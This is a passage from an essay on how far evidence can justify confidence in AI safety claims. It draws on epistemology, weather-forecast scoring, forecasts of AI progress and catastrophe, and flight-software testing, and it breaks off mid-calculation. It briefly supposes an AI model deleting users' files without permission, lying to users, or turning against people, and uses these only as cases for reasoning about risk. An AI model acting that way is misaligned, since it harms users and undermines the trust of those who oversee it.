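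A safety case can have the same problem. If it rests on 1,000 independent claims, each 99.9% probable, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Engineers could have excellent reasons to believe each claim and still be wrong to believe a conclusion that depends on all of them. They could be 99% confident in the whole set if each claim were 99.999% probable. This holds even if the claims are not independent, because the chance that at least one is false is never greater than the sum of their individual chances of being false.

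Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set as a whole is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some of her beliefs to make the set rational. It is hard to see which ones, because deleting the preface would mean ignoring her own record, and no longer believing the statements would leave her with nothing to publish. Makinson's later paper, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposes criteria for when to keep them.

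In *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, Hamami uses lotteries to argue that the Miller–Rabin test cannot give us knowledge that a number is prime. He compares the test to drawing balls from an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three-quarters are black. We draw many balls, putting each one back, and all are white. If we know from this that every ball in the urn is white, we can deduce that the next ball will not be black. But Hamami thinks most people would hesitate to say they know this before the draw, just as they would hesitate to say they know their lottery ticket will lose. In the same way, someone who knows a number is prime can deduce that it will pass the test with any base she has not yet tried.

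The argument is about knowledge, which most philosophers think requires more than justified belief. It also does not lead to Kyburg's contradiction, which arises because the 1,000 lottery claims cannot all be true. The urn claims are all true if every ball is white, so believing all of them is no riskier than believing that every ball is white. The safety case falls between the two, because its 1,000 independent claims could all be true but each adds its own risk of error. So before combining many confident claims about an AI system, we need to know whether they would fail separately or together.

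### What else belief might require

Suppose you hold one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. The draw has taken place, but you have not heard the result. You would probably not say flatly that your ticket has lost. You would say so if you then read a different winning number in the newspaper, even if newspapers misprint such numbers more often than once in a million times. So you seem more willing to believe the less probable claim. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake.

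Richard Foley defends the threshold view, on which a high enough credence makes a belief rational, and calls it the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. The best argument for it is that it makes sense of the preface case. The author may believe each statement in her book, because each is very probable, and may also believe that there is a mistake somewhere, because that is very probable too. But she may not combine her beliefs into a single belief that they are all true. A defender of the thesis can say that the lottery is no different, and that our reluctance to believe a ticket will lose is just caution about an unusually vivid possibility. The obvious objection is that the thesis gives no reason to prefer the weaker evidence in the newspaper case. The threshold also looks arbitrary, since the difference between a credence of 0.989 and one of 0.991 doesn't seem important.

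Martin Smith thinks our reaction to the newspaper is right. On his view, evidence justifies a belief only if it would be abnormal, and would call for some special explanation, for the belief to be false despite the evidence. He calls this normic support. An error in the newspaper would need such an explanation, because somebody must have made a mistake, but a win for your ticket would not, because some ticket had to win. Smith's view also lets us combine justified beliefs, because if A and B are each true in all the most normal situations that fit the evidence, they are true together in those situations.

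That last feature causes trouble with the preface. If every statement in the book has normic support, so does the claim that the book contains no mistakes, even if that claim has a probability of only 37%. It is odd to say that someone is justified in believing something she should think is probably false. The view also seems too strict about the primality test. If a composite number passed a hundred rounds, the only explanation might be bad luck with the bases, just as luck is the only explanation for a winning ticket. On Smith's account, we then appear not to be justified in believing that the number is prime, however many rounds it passes.

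Lara Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014) that belief depends on the kind of evidence we have as well as its strength. In one example, someone has stolen your phone, and only Jake and Barbara were in the room. All you know about them is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91, but it would be wrong to blame him, and Buchak thinks this is because you should not believe that he did it. The belief would still be unjustified if men were a thousand times as likely to steal phones, but a witness who saw Jake take the phone would justify it, even if witnesses are sometimes wrong.

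This is persuasive about blame. But the reason not to blame Jake might be that it is unfair to him, in which case the example shows little about belief in general. It is also hard to say which evidence is merely statistical, since we trust witnesses partly because they are usually right, which is also a statistic.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher draw the line more precisely, by asking whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would not have held it had it been false. They argue that beliefs based on statistical evidence usually fail this test. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 people at a stadium got in without paying, and the police arrest one of the crowd at random. The statistics make it 99% likely that he is guilty, but they would have been the same if he had paid. They say courts should care about sensitivity because the threat of arrest gives him no reason to buy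 a ticket if the police would arrest him whether or not he bought one.

The primality test does well on this account, because a composite number would almost certainly have failed it. Easwaran regards this as an important advantage over a lottery ticket. But sensitivity seems too strict as a general requirement. In an example that Hamami takes from Jonathan Vogel, someone leaves ice cubes out on a hot day and hours later believes that they have melted. Surely her belief is justified, even though she isn't there to see the ice cubes and would still believe they had melted if by some fluke they hadn't.

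### How the cost of error matters

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the amount of evidence we need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

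Simple arithmetic supports him, at least about actions. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is not, while holding it back brings neither. With a credence p that it is safe, release is worthwhile on average only if

p × B > (1 − p) × L

which means that p must be greater than L / (L + B). If the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the developer needs a credence above 0.99. If it would be 9,999 times as large, she needs more than 0.9999.

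Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, for example, and the two uses call for different standards of evidence. Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.999 has accepted that figure as correct, and had to decide when she had done enough work to report it. Rudner seems right, but Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because a regulator can do more with a probability and an account of where it came from than with only a statement that the model is safe.

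### "This model will not delete files without permission"

Suppose a developer is 99.9% confident that her model won't delete any user's files without permission in its first year. Under the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 99%, she may believe that it won't. But this doesn't entitle her to believe that the model will avoid all of a thousand equally unlikely failures.

Smith would want to know how a deletion could happen. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If an unlucky sequence of choices could lead the model to delete a file, a deletion might need no more explanation than a winning ticket, and the developer should not believe that it won't happen. But if the operating system blocks every deletion the user has not approved, a deletion would mean something had broken. The developer could then be justified in believing that the model will delete nothing, even if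 her credence were the same in both cases.

On Buchak's view, the fact that 99.9% of similar models have behaved well can raise the developer's credence that hers will too, but it does little to justify believing it. If she relied on that fact, she would be judging her model by its group, as Jake's accuser judges Jake. For belief, she would need evidence about this particular model, and it is not clear whether its own test results would count as such evidence or as more statistics.

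On Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's account, whether the developer's belief is sensitive depends on whether the tests would have gone differently if the model were going to delete files. If the model deletes files only when a disk is nearly full, and every test used an empty disk, the results would have been just as clean. Her belief would then not be sensitive, and her credence of 0.999 would probably be too high as well.

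On Rudner's view, whether a credence of 0.999 is high enough would depend on what is in the files. It might be ample for easily replaced drafts and far too low for the only copies of a hospital's records.

To decide whether to release the model, the developer needs a credence that it is safe and an estimate of the consequences. It makes no difference whether she also believes that it is safe. Belief matters more for what she does afterwards. Nobody can keep track of a probability for every component of a large system, so engineers treat some claims as settled and build on them. The developer may tell the hospital that it does not need backups, because the model never deletes anything without permission. The hospital would be better off knowing the probability that this is true. If it is 0.999, the hospital has a one in a thousand chance of losing some of its records, and backups are cheap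 enough to be worth keeping.

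## Weather forecasters and forecasters of AI: what a track record shows

The hospital can rely on a figure of 0.999 only if it has reason to trust the developer who states it. A theorem provides that reason for the Miller–Rabin test, but for most forecasts the best reason available is the forecaster's record. Weather forecasters have one of the longest records, because they state probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained. People who forecast AI have a much shorter record, and nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

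### Scoring a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on ten days and a 20% chance on ten others. It rains on eight of the 80% days and two of the 20% days. She is perfectly calibrated, because it rained as often as she said it would. A colleague gives rain a 50% chance on all twenty days. It rains on ten of them, so he is perfectly calibrated too, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

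In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score that distinguishes the two. A wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between the outcome and the stated probability. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. When the forecaster says 80%, each wet day adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each dry day adds 0.8² = 0.64, so eight wet days and two dry ones add up to 1.6. Her 20% days also add up to 1.6, so her score over the twenty days is 3.2 / 20 = 0.16. Her colleague, who says 50% every day, scores 0.5² = 0.25.

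Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to break the score down:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To find the calibration error, we group the days by the stated probability, square the gap between that probability and the fraction of days in each group when it rained, and average over all the days. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's fraction of rainy days and the overall fraction, so it measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is the overall fraction of rainy days multiplied by the fraction of dry days, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it depends only on the weather.

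Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero. Her resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, so her Brier score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. His resolution is zero, so his score is 0.25.

Another forecaster says 100% when she says 80% and 0% when she says 20%. His resolution is also 0.09, but his calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04, so he scores 0.20. He could correct this error without learning any meteorology, by noticing that his forecasts are right only 80% of the time. The man who always says 50% would have to learn something about the weather to improve his score.

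Forecasters also get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better, and someone whose credence in rain is 0.8 should expect a score of 0.16 if she says 80%, 0.17 if she says 70% and 0.20 if she says 100%.

Forecasters' scores are comparable only on the same questions or equally hard ones. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a person who says 1% every day will score about 0.01 with no skill. The same problem arises in scoring forecasts of rare failures.

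The US Weather Bureau began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. In 1977 Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler published an analysis of thousands of these forecasts, made in Chicago over four years. The stated probabilities were close to the observed frequencies over nearly the whole range, and the forecasters did not achieve this by staying near the average chance of rain. Other professionals have done much worse. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead reported that doctors at a clinic greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia.

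Weather forecasters have several advantages over doctors. They make the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year, they can consult computer models, and they learn the outcome every time. Rain is also easy to define, and the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains.

### What calibration cannot show

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that an ideal Bayesian who updates her credences on each day's weather before making the next forecast must be certain that her forecasts will eventually match the observed frequencies. She cannot wonder whether she is calibrated in the long run, though it might seem that a careful forecaster should be able to.

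A weather forecaster who uses the same credences to forecast rain and to predict her own success must be sure that she will be calibrated in the long run. Suppose she is sure that it rains each day with probability 0.8, independently of other days. She must then also be sure that it will rain on 80% of days in the long run, and if it does, her forecasts will be calibrated. Dawid showed that the same holds however complicated her opinions are. It also holds for a selection of days, such as every Monday after a wet Sunday, as long as she selects them using only what she knows beforehand.

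The ideal Bayesian's certainty is no evidence that she is right, because a Bayesian with absurd opinions would be just as certain. She gives zero probability to her forecasts staying wrong forever. Real forecasters can do better than this ideal by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes and asking whether their whole approach is mistaken.

David Oakes proved in 1985 that no fixed forecasting method can be calibrated for every possible pattern of weather. An opponent who controlled the weather and read each forecast first could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. It would then rain every time the forecaster thought rain unlikely and never when she thought it likely. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but people sometimes do. If a government bans a model because of a forecast that it will cause a disaster, the forecast may fail because the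 ban prevented the disaster.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay well calibrated against this opponent if she chooses her forecasts partly at random and he has to settle the weather before he sees her choice. In a simpler method that Foster published a year later, she keeps a separate record for each probability she uses. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of her 40% days and on fewer than 50% of her 50% days. She now picks between 40% and 50% at random. If it rains, her record improves if she picked 50% and worsens if she picked 40%. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. The opponent can't be sure of harming her record, and with the right odds for the random pick, she can keep her long-run calibration error as small as she likes.

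A forecaster who uses Foster and Vohra's method can become well calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, as long as she keeps learning the outcomes. A good calibration record therefore does not show that she understands what she is forecasting. Good resolution is better evidence of understanding, because the method does not guarantee any.

### When a record justifies a credence

Some philosophers make calibration central to justification, extending the reliabilist idea that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Jeff Dunn proposed in 2015 that a process for forming credences is reliable if it is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims to which it gives a credence of 0.8 are true. A year later Weng Hong Tang proposed judging a credence by the grounds it is based on. On this view, someone who gives rain a credence of 0.8 because the sky is dark is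 justified if the objective probability of rain is about 0.8 when the sky looks like that.

These views are attractive because an outsider can apply them without knowing how the forecaster thinks. But on a simple version, the man who says 50% every day is as justified as anyone, even if he has just watched his barometer fall. Richard Pettigrew's account avoids this result because a justified credence must match the objective probability given all the person's grounds, including the barometer. Pettigrew also argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, properly understood, imply that the same credences are justified as his does, but don't explain why we should care about justification. He explains it by connecting justified credences with accurate ones.

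All these accounts need a rule for which past cases count. Suppose a forecaster has given a 90% chance to each of a hundred claims and ninety were true, so she looks perfectly calibrated. Of those hundred claims, 90 were about elections and the economy, and 84 of them were true. The other ten were about AI, and only six were true. If she now gives a 90% chance that the next AI model will pass some test, her whole record suggests a credence of 0.9, but her record on AI suggests 0.6.

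Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and there is no general rule for picking the right one. Her record on AI looks more relevant, but it covers only ten cases. If they were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 1% chance of getting six or fewer right, so her record would be good evidence that she is overconfident about AI. The evidence would be much weaker if a single unexpected discovery settled several of the questions at once.

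### The record on AI progress

Something like this has happened to the best human forecasters. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers now know the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the results. Three of the AI questions asked how well language models would score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Another asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

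| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. They were surely not independent, since one advance in AI could raise every score. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four could not be higher than the chance of the least likely one. The superforecasters gave their least likely outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts gave theirs 8.6%, so the four results together were very unexpected for both groups, and more so for the superforecasters.

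The forecasters underestimated some technologies and overestimated others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to be removing more carbon dioxide from the air than they were. Adding the same amount of progress to every forecast would therefore not have corrected them. Across all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends, or even one that assumed no change.

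Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts blame bad luck and see the missed AI forecasts as one large correlated failure, after which the forecasters should do better. Others suspect the usual method of good forecasters, which is to start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. This may work badly when a technology improves as fast as AI has. Forecasters who reasoned from a big idea, such as the claim that larger models trained on more data keep getting better, may have had an advantage they usually lack.

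Later forecasts help decide between these explanations, because the people who made them already knew about some of the earlier surprises. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the harder problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. However, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The leading models had each solved one before, and together they had solved three.

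Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made a broader comparison of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Todd concluded in October 2026 that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, as did Todd. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Errors are harder to dismiss as bad luck when forecasters keep making the same mistake after seeing the results.

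*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that describes very fast progress towards superintelligent AI, erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the quantities they had predicted was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July 2026 they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%. They were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average it. Giving every prediction equal weight in the original grading produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse measure.

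These percentages measure speed rather than calibration. A scenario describes one course of events, so it has no Brier score, and a pace of 75% does not mean that three-quarters of the predictions came true. But the grading shows that people who expected extremely fast progress were more accurate than many would have guessed.

By November the same group thought that one part of the scenario had arrived early. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this would put AI's contribution to speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI systems that a company would prefer to all its human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless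 someone deliberately slows progress. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, which is rough: METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to three times. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

None of these track records covers how AI systems behave. A person could predict exactly when a model will win a mathematics medal without being able to predict whether it will lie to its users, so developers' forecasts of a particular model's misbehaviour need their own track record.

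### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems now make forecasts too, and because they can answer thousands of questions, they build up a track record much faster than people can. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. Some of its questions are about how a published statistic will change, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

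This means that the data were too weak to show a difference, though one may still exist. The superforecasters had also made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned new human forecasts for autumn 2026.

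Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that an AI system could score well on ForecastBench's market questions just by copying the market price. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current price, which is already a good forecast. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the chance that one of so many would get lucky. Much of the apparent skill in these forecasts may come from the market price.

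AI forecasting systems have improved. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives four quarterly comparisons between bots and professional forecasters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals led in all four, though one lead could have been due to chance. In September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, which are less rigorous than a head-to-head test.

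This record may not carry over to other questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions with known answers are mostly those that resolve soonest. Astral Codex Ten adds that a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Regulators mostly need such answers. AI systems also seem to share the human tendency to underestimate AI progress. Telling them to adopt the view of people who expect fast progress doesn't help much, because they raise every estimate about AI without working out what that view implies.

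### Forecasts of catastrophe

Forecasters cannot build up a track record on human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together people who disagreed about the danger. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. After each participant had spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

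The sceptics gave a probability of 99.88% to reaching 2100 without a catastrophe, and the concerned group gave it 80%. That outcome is therefore only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' view as on the concerned group's. A person who started with a credence of 0.5 in each view, and saw no catastrophe by 2100, would then have a credence of about 0.56 in the sceptics' view. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but that evidence would come too late to help anyone prevent the catastrophe.

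We cannot yet use short-term accuracy to decide whether to trust the forecasters who are more worried about AI or those who are less worried. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions that have already resolved had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought AI and other threats were. This does not prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions.

The disagreement is partly about which past events AI resembles. *Forecasting AI (Overview)* introduces an essay that starts from the frequency of past catastrophes and extinctions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that the concerned group was impressed by cases in which more intelligent species wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. Both groups appeal to history, and no record of past forecasts shows which comparison is better.

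Some critics conclude that governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the probabilities do not come from a validated model or method, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers see. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for the evidence and give the number itself no weight. The essay adds that governments owe the public an explanation when they restrict people's freedom.

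The critics are right that the number alone deserves little weight. But their argument applies equally to estimates of 0.12% and 20%, so it doesn't justify assuming that the risk is small. A government that does nothing is also making a decision, which would be wrong if the risk were high enough. It would do better to examine the arguments behind the estimates than to average the estimates or ignore them.

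### From small losses to large ones

Forecasters can get feedback by forecasting smaller disasters as well. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford described a project that does this, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, is taking part. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses, which people can observe.

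How much we can learn about large disasters from small ones depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose AI causes one accident per decade that kills at least a thousand people. An accident that killed a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, would be 800,000 times as deadly. If accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, and this pattern holds at every scale, we should expect one that kills at least 800 million people about every eight million years. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes accidents only about three times as rare, we should expect one about every 9,000 years. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly 900, and we could not tell from a few small accidents which pattern is right.

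There is also little reason to expect one pattern to hold for disasters of every size, because small and large ones may have different causes. In a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. We would learn something about power grids from a power cut caused by a faulty AI controller, but little about whether a more capable system might deliberately turn against people.

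Suppose a person has a credence of 0.1 that AI poses a serious threat of global catastrophe. She thinks an accident that kills a thousand people has a 60% chance of happening by 2035 if the threat is serious and a 40% chance if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An accident would raise her credence to about 0.14, and no accident by then would lower it to about 0.07. These invented figures are fairly favorable to the method, because many ordinary accidents would be just as likely whether or not the threat is serious.

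Accidents also change what people do next. Some forecasters in the survey expected warning events to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a bad accident could make a catastrophe less likely, even though it is evidence that AI is dangerous.

The project can still show whether its AI forecasters are calibrated about losses of a billion pounds, which is useful to insurers and regulators. It could also expose a forecaster who always underestimates the risk. But the forecasts of mass death will depend mostly on assumptions that a track record on smaller losses does not test.

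### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is the wrong way to report such uncertain risks. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you have evidence that one side in six has a star, so your "belief" in a star on the next roll is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. A third of the sides you have seen have stars, so you might put the probability at 1/3.

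Belief in this technical sense measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them is due to ignorance. Lohn therefore suggests reporting the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance as three numbers that add up to one. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

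A probability of 0.25 could mean very different things. One expert might assign 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 to no catastrophe and nothing to ignorance. Another, with almost no evidence either way, might assign 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to no catastrophe and 0.996 to ignorance, which makes the plausibility of a catastrophe 0.997. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

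A Bayesian can reply that probabilities already express this ignorance. The die has one, two, three or four stars. If you think each hidden side is independently as likely as not to have a star, the probabilities of these totals are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and your credence in a star on the next roll is 5/12, or about 0.42. You can report the whole list as well as the average, just as the owner of the bent coin could say that its bias was either 90% or 10%. Belief and plausibility give only the lowest and highest possible chances of a star, 1/6 and 4/6. If the die then lands on a star, you can update the list with Bayes's rule, and your credence in another star rises to about 0.47.

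Lohn could fairly object that the visible sides give you no reason to think the hidden ones are as likely as not to have stars. If you gave each hidden side a one in three chance instead, your credence would be 1/3. The Bayesian has to choose a prior, and has much less to guide that choice for AI catastrophe than for a die.

But people still have to make the choice when they act. Suppose someone offers you a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if the die shows a star. A belief of 1/6 and a plausibility of 4/6 are not enough to decide whether to buy it. You could always act on the lower number, or always on the higher one, but then you would be choosing how much weight to give your ignorance, roughly as you do when you choose a prior. Regulators who always acted on plausibility would have to treat almost any disaster they knew little about as nearly certain.

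Combining experts' opinions is also difficult because the result depends on what their remaining uncertainty means and which rule is used. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule reduces both belief and plausibility to 0.042, while another gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that no rule is always best. People have also had far more practice at calibrating probabilities than at judging belief and plausibility.

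Lohn's extra questions are worth asking even for a Bayesian who would turn the answers back into probabilities. The two experts who both say 0.25 should get the same weight in a decision that has to be made today. If the decision can wait, the expert who assigns 0.996 to ignorance has given a good reason to pay for more research first.

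## Flight-control software: how much failure-free testing can show

Engineers who write aircraft software also have to make claims about disasters that almost never happen. On a modern airliner, computers help move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, so a serious enough software fault could bring the aircraft down. Regulators in the United States and Europe want failures this severe to be so unlikely that nobody should expect one in the whole working life of all aircraft of one type. This means a probability of at most 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The figure is decades old, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that it is still in the rules.

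A target of one failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years, is reasonable for software used across a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that if one critical system on each aircraft failed at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. If each aircraft had ten such systems, failing independently, the chance would be about 65%.

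### The rule of three

Suppose a program has passed n independent trials without failing, and its unknown probability of failure in each trial is p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on p, we find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, which gives

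p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A program with a failure rate above 3/n would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once in n trials. For example, the 520 clean answers in Kaur's safety test give an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate. This does not mean we should be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.6%, because how confident we should be also depends on our prior.

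To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 10^-9 per hour, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten this to 34 years, provided that nobody changed the software. Testing works much better for easier targets. A system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency might be allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand, and 3,000 demands without a failure are enough to support that.

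The rule also relies on assumptions about the tests. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* lists two: the testers must notice every failure, and each situation must be as likely in the tests as in real use. Faster computers can run many more simulated flights, but this does not make the simulator more realistic.

### Why better statistics do not close the gap

Programmers normally fix the faults they find, so perhaps they could estimate reliability by extrapolating from the improvement after each fix. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this with data from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one fault, and on fewer than one in a thousand after they removed six. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach a one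 in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second.

Testing has diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

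Butler and Finelli found one kind of system that engineers can test in a practical amount of time. Suppose a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. If the system fails at the target rate, they can expect to test for only about 1.3 years before seeing a failure. But a flight-control system reads its sensors at least ten times a second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than running it normally.

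Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a program that has not yet failed is likely to keep going. Suppose we know nothing about its failure rate beforehand and treat every rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a one in a thousand chance of running for another million hours. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, we would need to have seen a billion already.

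People can reasonably object to this way of representing ignorance, but other reasonable choices give results of roughly the same size. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone highly confident in such software after a feasible amount of testing must have been highly confident beforehand.

### What a prior belief can add

Before engineers test flight software, they know who wrote it, how reviewers checked it and how earlier versions behaved. A full Bayesian prior would turn this knowledge into a probability for every possible failure rate, but hardly anyone could defend a prior that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior she can defend and assumes the worst about the rest.

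Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, apply the method to software that may have no dangerous faults at all. Suppose an assessor has a credence of 0.9 that a program has none. If she is right, it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. If she is wrong, it fails on each demand with some probability q, about which she claims to know nothing. After n demands without failure, the chance that it fails on the next one is

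0.1 × q × (1 − q)^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^n)

The top line is the probability that the program is faulty, passes n demands and then fails. The bottom line is the probability that it passes n demands, whether or not it is faulty. After 10,000 clean demands, the result depends on q as follows:

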